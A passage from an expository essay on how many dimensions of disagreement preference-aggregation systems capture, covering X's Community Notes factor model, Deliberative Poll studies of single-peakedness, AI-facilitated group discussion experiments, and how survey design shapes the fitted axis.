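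Comparing how much the notes' positions vary along each fitted axis is a quicker way to count dimensions, but a developer who used it would find as many as they had allowed for, because a model fills any spare dimension with noise. With two factors, the variation in the June data splits 57% to 43%, which seems to make the second axis nearly as important as the first. But when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random among the pairs of raters and notes, which destroys any real viewpoint, the variation still split 50% to 50%, even though the two-factor model predicted hidden ratings no better than a model without factors. Fitting three factors to the July data gave shares of 36%, 33% and 31%, although the third factor barely improved the predictions.

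The held-out test also has a weakness, because it reports an average. The third factor reduces the mean squared error by about half of one per cent. That could be a negligible improvement spread evenly over all the ratings, or it could come entirely from 1% of them, in which case the third factor would have roughly halved the squared error on those ratings if their error had been typical. In the screen-reader example with a common rating scale, an average over everyone would make the second axis look minor, while errors calculated user by user would show ten people whom the model hardly describes. A developer who wants to know whether one axis is enough should therefore run the test for each user or group, and treat a small average gain as inconclusive.

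### The case for keeping one factor

X's worry about overfitting was reasonable, and Goyal and colleagues defend the single factor on similar grounds. A typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so the model has to estimate each rater's position from little data. A second factor may fit noise, which would also make the note intercepts less reliable. They add that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because polarised parties can produce such a fit by themselves.

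Their own figures show the drawback of adding a second factor. They took notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, estimated each note's intercept from a random sample of those ratings, and compared that estimate with the same model's later one. The table gives the mean squared error of X's standard model after rescaling.

| Ratings in the sample | Error with one factor | Error with two factors |
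|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.961 |
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.543 |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.275 |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

With ten ratings, the second factor makes the error 17% larger. With 80 it makes almost no difference, and with 160 the two-factor model is slightly more accurate. The median note in the June 2026 data had 37 ratings, so the second factor would increase the error for a typical note by around 10%. Accuracy with few ratings matters for a fact-checking system, because a correction is most useful while people are still sharing the post.

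However, the comparison measures how quickly each model reaches its own later estimate, and a model can settle quickly on a misleading number. The held-out tests come closer to measuring accuracy, and adding the second factor clearly improves those results. With hundreds of millions of ratings, overfitting is no longer a good reason to ignore the second factor, though it is still a reason for caution with new notes and new raters.

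### Is the second axis a viewpoint?

An axis can improve predictions without being a viewpoint. It might only record what a note is about, or how contentious it is. Andreou and Sirivianos tested these explanations on the two topics whose notes lie furthest out on the second axis, COVID and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia. The test had three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's two positions from 45.9 million ratings of notes on eight other topics.
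2. Hold those positions fixed, and estimate the positions of the COVID or Ukraine notes from half of their ratings.
3. Predict the other half.

| Topic | Error without factors | Error with the first axis | Error with both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis reduced the error more than the first did. People's ratings of notes about guns, scams or immigration therefore helped predict which of them would like a given note about vaccines. The subject of the notes cannot explain this, since the raters' positions came entirely from other subjects. Contentiousness cannot explain it either, because knowing that a note divides people is not enough to predict which people will like it. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the raters' positions on the second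 axis.

They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Two people can vote for the same party and still differ on whether to believe a health agency. The positions of the topics fit this reading. COVID and Ukraine lie at the edge of the second axis, while immigration, which divides raters most on the first axis, lies near the centre of the second.

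The name is provisional because the researchers had no direct measure of anybody's trust in institutions. The second axis in the transfer test also correlates only weakly with the axis they named (0.26), and just as strongly with the political one. The test therefore shows that some second viewpoint carries over between topics, but not that it is the one they named. Raters' general leniency, or a curved relationship with the political axis, could also carry over. Region and language may matter too, since X's own groupings by region, country or language account for 7.1% of the variation on the second axis among raters with at least 50 ratings.

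Another reason not to rely on the axes' names is that rotating both axes together doesn't change the model's predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos follow the usual convention of calling the direction with the most variation the first axis. The data support a claim about the number of dimensions much better than a claim about what each one means.

### Notes that divide raters on the second axis

If raters disagree along two axes, a note can unite left and right and still divide people on the other axis. Andreou and Sirivianos selected the 20% of notes that divide raters least on politics, then sorted them by distance from the centre of the second axis. The table shows how many of these notes X published.

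| Minimum number of ratings | Published, fifth nearest the centre | Published, fifth furthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial filter | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Part of the gap in the top row comes from the number of ratings. Notes far out on the second axis receive 58 ratings on average, compared with 118 for those near the centre, and X rarely publishes a note with few ratings. Comparing only notes with at least 100 ratings reduces the ratio between the two groups from about seventeen to about six.

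Adding a second factor would not lead X to publish these notes under its present rule, as Andreou and Sirivianos stress. X decides by the note intercept, and the notes furthest from the centre have low intercepts in both models. When no minimum number of ratings is required, their intercepts average 0.581 with one factor and 0.563 with two, compared with 0.793 and 0.801 for the notes nearest the centre. X's limit on the size of the factor doesn't explain the gap, since the notes furthest out have smaller one-factor values than most.

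A simplified case shows what the single factor loses. Raters are divided equally into four groups (trusting left, distrustful left, trusting right and distrustful right), and the baseline is 0.5. Every trusting rater gives one note a 1, and every distrustful rater gives it a 0. All the raters mark a second note "somewhat helpful".

| Note | One-factor fit | Two-factor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting raters approve, distrustful raters do not | Intercept 0, factor 0 | Intercept 0, factors 0 and 0.5 |
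| Everyone finds it somewhat helpful | Intercept 0, factor 0 | Intercept 0, factors 0 and 0 |

The one-factor fit gives both notes the same numbers, even though half of the raters, from both political sides, fully endorse the first note and nobody fully endorses the second. Similarly, the intercept represented the screen-reader users' need as a mild preference shared by everyone. With two factors, a platform could at least distinguish the two notes and decide whether to treat them differently.

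The low publication rate doesn't prove that X withholds good notes, because some of these notes may be less helpful and nobody has checked their accuracy. The researchers estimated the positions themselves because X does not release its own estimates. Only the decisions to publish come from X.

### One factor in thirteen countries

An earlier study, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), gives a more favourable picture of the single factor. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. X had developed the system in the United States, where researchers usually describe politics with one dimension, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wanted to know whether the factor would still be meaningful in other countries.

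They could not look up the raters' politics, since contributors' profiles aren't linked to their ordinary accounts. Instead, they estimated the politics of people whose posts had received notes, based on which members of parliament those people followed. In each country, they found the main dimension along which accounts differ in whom they follow. They then tested whether a post author's position on that dimension predicts which side of X's axis the notes on their posts fall on.

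In all 13 countries studied, authors' places on the line help predict which side most of their notes fall on. Given two random authors, one with notes mostly on the positive side and one with notes mostly on the negative side, their places on the line put them in the right order about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress are on one side, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members are on the other.

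The axis means different things in different countries. In France, an author's left-right position predicts the side fairly well, scoring 79% on the same measure, while their attitude to elites scores only 59%. In Argentina, attitudes to elites score 86% and left-right position only 68%. X fits one set of positions for the whole world, but the raters in each country largely determine what the axis represents for that country's notes. Many contributors also rate American notes, which keeps left and right on the same sides across countries.

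These results are compatible with a second axis. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also predicted the side from two political dimensions together, left-right position and attitudes to elites. The pair scored 81% on average, against 78% for left-right position alone and about the same as the single line based on whom accounts follow. But the side is the sign of X's single factor, and a second dimension can be important to how people rate notes while doing little to predict a number that mostly follows the first. Their study validates X's existing factor but doesn't test whether that factor misses something in raters' behaviour, which is the purpose of the held-out test. The Argentine result hints that a single factor represents two divides by following whichever one matters more locally or a mixture of both.

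### The cost of requiring agreement

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a different problem, which gets worse as the factor captures the main political divide more closely. They compared notes about four national elections with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes that X published | All notes that X published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
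| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, election notes were less than half as likely to be published as notes in general, and in the other three countries they were about a quarter less likely. By contrast, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which people of all parties dislike.

A second factor would not help here. Election notes mostly divide raters along the axis that X's model already represents, and the rule withholds them because the two sides disagree. This problem comes from requiring agreement, and it would exist even if all disagreement were one-dimensional. Having only one axis causes a different problem, because the model can't record other kinds of disagreement.

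Figures from Andreou and Sirivianos help separate the two. The table gives each topic's average distance from the centre of the political axis, its average position on the second axis, and the share of its notes that X published.

| Topic | Distance on the first axis | Position on the second axis | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology | 0.284 | −0.056 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
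| Guns | 0.431 | −0.034 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |

Notes about elections and immigration have low publication rates because these topics divide left from right. Notes about Ukraine divide the political sides hardly more than notes about AI do, yet X published far fewer of them. COVID notes resemble gun notes on the first axis but have a somewhat lower publication rate. We would expect this extra shortfall on Ukraine and COVID if disagreement on the second axis lowers a note's intercept.

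Topics differ in other ways too, and the keywords used to sort the notes are mostly English and cover only a fifth of them. X published just 6.3% of notes about Israel and Gaza, even though their political distance is only 0.403. Their average position on the second axis is moderate (−0.091), but the notes are spread widely around it, about as widely as on the first axis.

A shortage of raters can be mistaken for either problem. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Greek notes lie further out on the second axis than average, but they also have a median of only 19 ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the publication rate for Greek notes rose to 11.68%, with a margin of error that includes the global rate. More Greek raters would probably help these notes more than a better model of disagreement would.

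X decides how much agreement a note needs, partly through the penalties it sets in training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the five-to-one ratio between these penalties arbitrary, and warn that changing it directly affects how many notes appear to have support from both sides. X's researchers chose a heavy penalty on intercepts because they considered it riskier to show a bad note than to withhold a good one. During an election, withholding a good note may be worse, since a false claim can go uncorrected until after the vote. But the study did not check whether the withheld notes were accurate, so it doesn't show how many useful corrections voters missed.

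If X added a second axis, it would have to decide what counts as agreement. Andreou and Sirivianos set out two options. X could require support from both sides of both axes, which would be stricter than the current rule. A vaccine note would then need support from left and right, and from both trusting and distrustful people. Alternatively, X could accept support across either axis. It could then publish a vaccine note that unites left and right but not the trusting and the distrustful. It could also publish notes that split left from right but unite people on the second axis, of which it currently publishes 0.45%.

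The second axis also lacks an obvious dividing line. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the political axis form two clusters, so "both sides" has a fairly clear meaning. Positions on the second axis are spread continuously, so X would have to choose how far apart two raters must be for their agreement to count as bridging.

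## Whether deliberation can produce a shared axis

If X adds a second axis to Community Notes, its engineers will decide what the axis represents and what counts as agreement on it. Political theorists have proposed leaving that kind of decision to the people affected, who would discuss the question until they saw it as a choice along one line, and only then vote. The axis would come from their discussion instead of being imposed, and the median user's favourite would be a compromise on terms that everybody recognised.

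### Three steps to meta-agreement

Advocates of deliberation used to hope that a good enough discussion would end in unanimity, leaving nothing to vote on. In the early 2000s the political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List set the more modest aim of meta-agreement, List's name for agreement on the dimension but not on the answer. List and colleagues describe how it could lead to single-peaked preferences in three steps, with the supply of electricity as their example:

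1. Participants settle on a dimension. They notice that some sources of power are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, so they come to see the decision as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They put the options in the same order along it. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that natural gas is cleaner and costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs more again.
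3. Each participant picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. Someone who cares most about the environment might rank wind first, gas second and coal last.

Gas lies between the other two, so nobody who has taken all three steps ranks it last, and majority votes can't produce a cycle.

Preferences can also come to fit a shared axis with much less thought. People may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which List and colleagues call cue-taking. If the politicians' rankings nearly fit one axis, the public's will too.

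### How to measure closeness to an axis

List and colleagues tested the proposal with data from Deliberative Polls, a format that co-author James Fishkin helped develop. Researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, with moderators who don't steer them towards or away from consensus, and question panels of experts and policymakers. At the end, they answer the original questions again. Nine of these events asked participants to rank three to five options, on thirteen issues in all.

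Few large groups fit an axis perfectly, so the study uses a measure called *S*, the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one axis. In the first profile of medical answers, *S* is 1. In the second profile, 33 of the 100 users rank the balanced answer last, so the axis from cautious to frank fits only the other 67. No other axis fits more users, so *S* is 0.67.

That sounds respectable for a profile with a majority cycle, but *S* can't fall much lower with three options. For *k* options and no ties, its floor is

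2^(*k*−1) / *k*!

Each person's ranking of *k* options fits 2^(*k*−1) of the *k*! possible ways to order those options along an axis. An ordering picked at random therefore fits that fraction of the group on average, and the best ordering fits at least that fraction. The minimum *S* is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so an *S* of 0.67 is no sign of structure with three options but indicates a good deal of it with five.

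Even a very high *S* does not rule out a cycle. Suppose 50 users rank the medical answers C-B-F, another 50 rank them B-F-C, and one ranks them F-C-B. All but the last user fit the same axis, yet C beats B by 51 to 50, B beats F by 100 to 1, and F beats C by 51 to 50. Such cases are unusual. When List and colleagues generated a million random profiles of three options, those with a higher *S* were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

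### What happened over the weekend

The table shows *S* before and after each event. The last column rescales the value after the event so that 0% is the floor and 100% is a perfect fit.

| Issue | Options | Floor | *S* before | *S* after | Rescaled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Sharing property taxes, New Haven | 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 70% |
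| Electricity goals, Texas (one poll) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 37% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (average of two polls) | 5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 43% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 33% |
| British monarchy | 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0% |

The figures for the monarchy lie slightly below the floor because some participants were indifferent between options, and the formula assumes that nobody is.

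Across the thirteen issues, *S* rose by 0.10 on average. It rose more on less salient issues, meaning those that had received less public attention. The average rise was 0.14 on electricity policies and tax sharing, which few people had thought about, and 0.12 on the more familiar electricity goals. On the last three issues in the table, which had been in the news, *S* hardly changed on average. List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed those issues informally, so a weekend of deliberation added little. This is encouraging for AI developers because few users have debated how much an assistant should hedge, so deliberation might raise *S* on that question.

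However, all three salient issues had three options, and all the others had four or five. The pattern survives when List and colleagues rescale *S* to allow for the floor, but it is still unclear how much of the difference is due to salience rather than the number of options. Nine of the thirteen issues also concern electricity in Texas, so the evidence covers fewer than thirteen separate subjects.

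Participants' first choices became more evenly spread on nine of the thirteen issues, so they did not simply come to agree. In the poll for WTU, a Texas utility, the most popular policy's share of first choices fell from 72% to 35%, while *S* rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Other research also finds no general tendency to converge. In the experiments that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes, deliberating groups moved together on some issues and apart on others.

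All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so discussion was not needed to produce one. Discussion also did not bring everyone onto one axis. Afterwards, between 19% and 67% of participants still had rankings that did not fit the best-fitting axis, so a median rule would not have guaranteed honest reports.

### Learning, and which axis people reach

If deliberation produces a shared axis by helping people understand the question, *S* should rise most among those who learn most. For ten of the issues, List and colleagues split participants by how many factual questions they could answer at the end. *S* rose by an average of 0.15 among those who knew more and 0.05 among those who knew less. On the three salient issues, it rose by 0.08 in the better-informed group and fell by 0.11 in the other.

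The researchers take this as evidence that participants did more than copy politicians. The comparison only partly supports that conclusion, because people were not randomly assigned to learn more, and recognising which ranking belongs to which political camp also takes knowledge. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion itself caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and in both halves *S* for tax sharing rose mainly around the tax session. *Beyond Polarization* gives a hint about the mechanism. At an event with 617 participants, support voiced in discussion predicted how a group's opinion would later shift, and the prediction was stronger when speakers justified their support well.

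The axes themselves are less impressive. Five of the Texas polls offered nearly the same four policies, and the best-fitting axis after discussion took three different forms:

- fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying power from elsewhere (two polls)
- renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying power from elsewhere (two polls)
- fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying power from elsewhere (one poll)

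If each weekend had led people to see the same trade-off between cost and the environment, the same order should have appeared each time. In these polls, 31% to 48% of participants did not fit the best axis, so another axis may have fitted nearly as well. The rise in *S* shows that rankings became more regular, but it is weak evidence that participants had a particular dimension in mind.

An axis that emerges from discussion may also not fit the preferences of people who were absent. Before the Australian poll, the best axis placed a directly elected president between a president chosen by parliament and the Queen, and the directly elected president was the Condorcet winner. Afterwards, the president chosen by parliament was in the middle and was the Condorcet winner. The researchers also re-interviewed 227 people who had not attended, and among them neither the axis nor the winner had changed.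 A developer who convened 300 users and adopted their axis for millions of others would risk the same mismatch.

### How much people have to agree on

Meta-agreement appeals to many theorists because it seems easier to reach than agreement on the answer and seems to leave more room for different views. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) dispute both claims in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* by working out what each of the three steps requires.

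Participants must agree on two values to agree on a dimension. If they accepted frankness as the only thing that mattered, they would all want the frankest answer and rank the options identically. For their preferences to differ along a single dimension, they need a second value, such as caution, and must accept that an argument for one counts against the other.

The second step requires the two values to order the options in exactly opposite ways. It also requires everyone to agree on the facts and on what the words mean. The electricity example meets the first condition only while wind costs more than gas. If the price of wind falls until it lies between those of coal and gas, people who care only about cost will rank coal first, wind second and gas last, which does not fit the order coal, gas, wind. Many political arguments are about facts like these, with parties who share a goal but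 disagree about which policy would achieve it.

By the third step, anyone who has accepted the dimension and the order of the options along it looks irrational if their ranking still doesn't fit. Ottonelli and Porello reply that nobody can tell whether people meant the same thing by a word until they rank the options. The 33 users who rank the medical answers F-C-B might agree that the question is how frank to be, and that the balanced answer lies in the middle, and still like a mixture of frankness and caution least. If a developer removed their rankings as errors, the remaining rankings would fit the axis perfectly, but a third of the users would be excluded.

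They also argue that meta-agreement suppresses disagreement about what values such as "equality" or "sustainability" mean, a kind of pluralism that matters more than variety in rankings. A shared dimension requires people to agree on one meaning. It also turns values that were merely different into rivals, and makes anyone in the middle a mixture of the two extremes. People can agree on a policy without resolving these differences. In many countries, feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality have supported gender quotas, each for their own reasons.

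This is a strong case against meta-agreement as an ideal, but it doesn't show that discussion fails to produce single-peaked preferences, and Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may produce them. In the example where wind power has become cheaper, it is both cleaner and less expensive than gas, so everyone who cares about cost, the environment or some mixture of the two ranks wind above gas. Nobody ranks wind last, and the profile is single-peaked with wind in the middle, even though the order by cost is no longer the reverse of the order by environmental impact. Black's theorem still applies because its condition concerns only people's rankings, not their reasons for them.

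The reasons matter when someone adds an option. Suppose one participant orders coal, gas and wind by pollution and another orders them by price. If coal is the cheapest and wind the most expensive, they share an axis without knowing that they mean different things by it. If a planner then proposes power from an existing dam, which is clean and cheap, the first participant puts it beside wind and the second puts it beside coal. Energy planners add options occasionally, but a language model can add one with every answer. An axis without a shared meaning is therefore much less useful for an assistant than for a single vote on a fixed list.

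### A model in which discussion creates cycles

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used computer simulations to ask whether discussion has to help at all. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains how the model works. Participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking that minimises

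*b* × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from announced ranking)²

where *b*, between 0 and 1, is the listener's bias towards their own opinion. One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options that they order differently.

In these simulations, discussion usually moved groups closer to a single-plateaued profile, which is like a single-peaked one except that people may have several equal favourites next to one another. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences, whether or not they reached meta-agreement.

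A small example, without ties, shows how this can happen. Three users rank the medical answers C-B-F, B-C-F and F-B-C. Their preferences are single-peaked, and B beats both other answers two to one. Each user has a bias of 0.8, and the F-B-C user speaks first. The C-B-F user disagrees with the speaker on all three pairs. Keeping the original ranking gives 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, while changing one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, so this user makes the change. The new ranking can be B-C-F or C-F-B, which are equally good under the formula. The B-C-F user disagrees with the speaker on two pairs and keeps the original ranking, because that gives 0.8, while changing one pair gives 1.

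If the C-B-F user moves to C-F-B, this partial concession turns a single-peaked profile into a majority cycle in which C beats F, F beats B and B beats C, each by two to one. Any two users now disagree on exactly two pairs of options. With a bias of 0.8, no user changes their ranking when the difference is two, so further discussion changes nothing.

Participants in this model exchange rankings but not reasons, so the simulations are weak evidence about discussions in which people explain themselves. Sahrani reproduced some of the results and then built a different model, in which participants also influence each other's beliefs about where candidates stand on several policies. Discussion in that model reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to an axis. Sahrani also compared a version of the model with opinion changes at America in One Room, a large Deliberative Poll. Trust based on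 what the thesis calls ego predicted those changes better than trust based on how much participants knew. The best-informed participants may therefore not be the ones who persuade a group, which weakens the hope that discussion spreads their understanding of a question.

### AI facilitators

A weekend with trained moderators is too expensive for most decisions about an AI system, but software can moderate many groups at once. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can reproduce the effects of face-to-face Deliberative Polls. People seem to accept automated moderators. In a study cited in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants on Stanford's platform rated discussions with one as highly as human-led discussions on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

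In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that people's approval of a facilitator is a poor guide to what it does. They ran two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and split it again. One experiment compared three language models as facilitators. The other, with 225 groups, compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator.

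Neither experiment found a significant effect of facilitation on consensus, which the researchers measured by how similar the three members' allocations were. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first round's discussion, which left little room for facilitation to increase consensus. Participants also knew that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the real donations, so they had a reason to agree even without facilitation.

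The facilitators nevertheless affected where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals when they summed up, which made those proposals seem more official. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the exact sizes of the effects need confirming.

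Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, messages were no more evenly divided among the three members with a facilitator than without one, and people sent 14 messages per round with either facilitator, compared with 15 without. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where facilitators were shifting the results, so a developer could not have detected the shift by asking users whether the discussion had been fair.

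This experiment leaves open whether an AI facilitator helps people find a shared axis, because sharing an axis is different from reaching consensus. In the Deliberative Polls, *S* usually rose while first choices spread out. Groups of three are also too small to show much, because with three people and three charities, *S* is 2/3 if each charity is somebody's last choice and 1 otherwise.

No published study appears to have measured single-peakedness before and after a discussion mediated by AI. The closest studies measure other changes in opinion. *DeliberationBench* had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six language models, and found that their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of people in earlier Deliberative Polls. It measured the direction of these shifts, but not whether the resulting rankings fit a line. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*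 (2025) reports a workshop on AI regulation, held by the Taiwanese public consultation project vTaiwan, that used an index based on how widely opinions on each statement are spread. The index rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether AI developers must answer for harm caused by AI content, so views on that question moved slightly closer together. But ratings of one statement at a time can't show whether people's rankings of several options share an axis.

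Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the Deliberative Poll. They would ask a few hundred people to rank the same four or five options before and after discussion, and randomly assign groups to an AI facilitator, a human facilitator or none. They would report *S* next to its floor, along with the best-fitting axis. They should use several AI models, because a facilitator that sums up every discussion as a choice between caution and frankness might raise *S* just by repeating that description. If groups with different facilitators ended up on different axes, the axis would have come from the models, even if every participant felt that the group had found it.

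## Who decides which axis counts

The choice of axis can decide an outcome even when nobody's preferences change, so whoever chooses it has power over the result. The political scientist William Riker built a theory of politics around this idea in the 1980s. He argued that politicians who keep losing on the familiar dimension can win by raising another one that splits the majority, while winning politicians try to keep such dimensions out of the debate.

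Riker's best-known case is slavery in the United States before the Civil War. For decades the Democrats had won most national elections with a coalition of northern and southern voters. Riker argued that their opponents made an issue of slavery because it divided that coalition. In 1860 the Democrats split into northern and southern factions with rival candidates, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with about 40% of the vote.

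Suppose that of 100 voters, 35 are northern Democrats, 25 are southern Democrats and 40 are opponents. On economic policy, the Democrats win by 60 to 40. The opponents then promise to keep slavery out of new territories, which the Democrats can't match without losing the South. The northern Democrats agree with the promise, and if 11 of them care more about slavery than about economic policy, the opponents win by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind about either issue. Politicians can also keep a divisive issue off the agenda. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives used a gag rule to refuse debate on petitions against slavery.

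In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) examined every serious historical example of this kind, including the Civil War, and concluded that almost all the factual claims are wrong and that none of them should trouble a believer in democracy. In his view, manipulating dimensions is too rare, does too little harm and has too many remedies to count against majority rule. Slavery is a poor example of manipulation because it mattered enormously, whatever the motives of the politicians who raised it. The gag rule looks much more like an abuse.

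Mackie's point about remedies is harder to apply to AI systems. A party can see which issues its rivals raise, respond in public and raise others before the next election, but users of an assistant seldom know which questions its developer asked and have no obvious way to add one.

### Eight questions or four

Suppose a developer asks 100 users how permissive an assistant should be. Some questions are about blunt medical estimates and others are about dark jokes. Sixty users want the assistant to be permissive about medical estimates, and 40 want it to be permissive about jokes. The two views are independent, so 24 users want both, 36 want only the medical estimates, 16 want only the jokes and 24 want neither. Each user answers every question on an issue the same way, and the developer records each answer as +1 for permissive or −1 for strict.

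The developer then runs a principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted combination of answers on which people differ most. When users split 60 to 40, one answer has a variance of 0.96. Eight medical questions whose answers move together therefore contribute 8 × 0.96 = 7.68 units of variation, and four questions about jokes contribute 3.84. Because the issues are independent, the first component is the medical issue. It puts 60 users at the permissive end, and the developer announces that most users want a more permissive assistant.

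If the second survey has four medical questions and eight about jokes, its first component measures users' views on jokes. Sixty users are then at the strict end, and the developer announces the opposite of the first survey's result. The largest group, the 36 who want blunt estimates but no dark jokes, counts as permissive in the first survey and strict in the second.

Changing the number of questions is only one way to change the axis. The table varies the other choices while the users' views on jokes stay fixed.

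| Survey | Variation from the medical issue | Variation from jokes | First axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight medical questions, four on jokes | 7.68 | 3.84 | Medical |
| Four medical questions, eight on jokes | 3.84 | 7.68 | Jokes |
| Eight and four, medical answers recorded as ±0.5 | 1.92 | 3.84 | Jokes |
| Eight and four, asked of a group in which 90% agree on the medical issue | 2.88 | 3.84 | Jokes |

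The last row shows how the choice of respondents affects the axes. A question adds little to an axis of disagreement when respondents agree on it. A developer who recruits mostly doctors, for example, might lose the medical axis even with twice as many medical questions.

Giving the two issues equal weight is not a neutral solution. If each contributes the same amount of variation, every mixture of the two explains the answers equally well. Which mixture the software returns then depends on chance differences in the sample. Allowing two factors would keep both issues here, but a third issue with only two questions would then disappear.

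The developer also names the axis, since the software returns only a number for each user, not a label such as "permissive". If the name covers both issues, it is hard for anyone to notice that the axis reflects only one of them.

### Writers and heavy raters in Community Notes

Contributors to Community Notes, which has no fixed list of questions, in effect set the questions when they decide which posts need a note and what it should say. Andreou and Sirivianos matched almost two million notes to 298,833 authors who also rate notes, and found that 71.2% of the notes fall on the author's own side of the political axis, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this link may arise because people write and rate notes on the same subjects. Even so, if one side wrote more of the notes, everyone else's position would be inferred from their ratings of a set of notes that leans toward that side.

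A small group also supplies most of the ratings. The Gini coefficient of ratings per rater is 0.718, on a scale where 0 means everyone rates equally often and 1 means one person does all the rating. The most active 1% of raters give 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% give 61.5%. An average member of the top 1% gives about 54 times as many ratings as an average member of the bottom 90%.

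X fits its model by adding up squared errors over ratings rather than people, so someone with 1,000 ratings contributes 100 times as many terms to the sum as someone with ten. The penalty in the formula also pulls occasional raters towards the centre, where they have little effect on the axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos infer only that a small core of raters may be shaping the axis, and these figures support no stronger conclusion. If heavy raters disagree about the same things as everyone else, the axis would be the same without them. X could test this by refitting the model with each person's ratings weighted to the same total. The result would be noisier, since an occasional rater's position is hard to estimate, but a large change in the axis would show that it mainly reflects how heavy raters disagree.

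### Whether bridging changes the raters

A system can also shape its axis by changing how people rate. X made two changes in 2022 that might have done so. On 28 February it began using bridging to decide which notes to publish, replacing a majority rule that required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In September it introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum level of this score before they can write notes.

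*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies the first change by comparing English-language notes from the eight months before bridging with those from the seven months after it. It fits X's one-factor model to both periods. The raters' positions formed two clusters throughout, but the clusters became less distinct.

They found a similar change without using the model, by mapping which contributors rated whose notes well or badly. Their alignment score is 1 if contributors divide perfectly into two camps that each rate their own notes well and the other's badly, and 0 if the pattern of ratings is no more orderly than chance. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, but the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Among people who were already active before the change, alignment fell further, to 0.620, and the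 negative share reached 45%, so newcomers can't explain the result.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Rating Impact in *Auditing the Auditors*. They found that after 1 October 2022, the share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

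The researchers explain this with a model in which contributors compromise between what they think and what they expect X to decide:

reported rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

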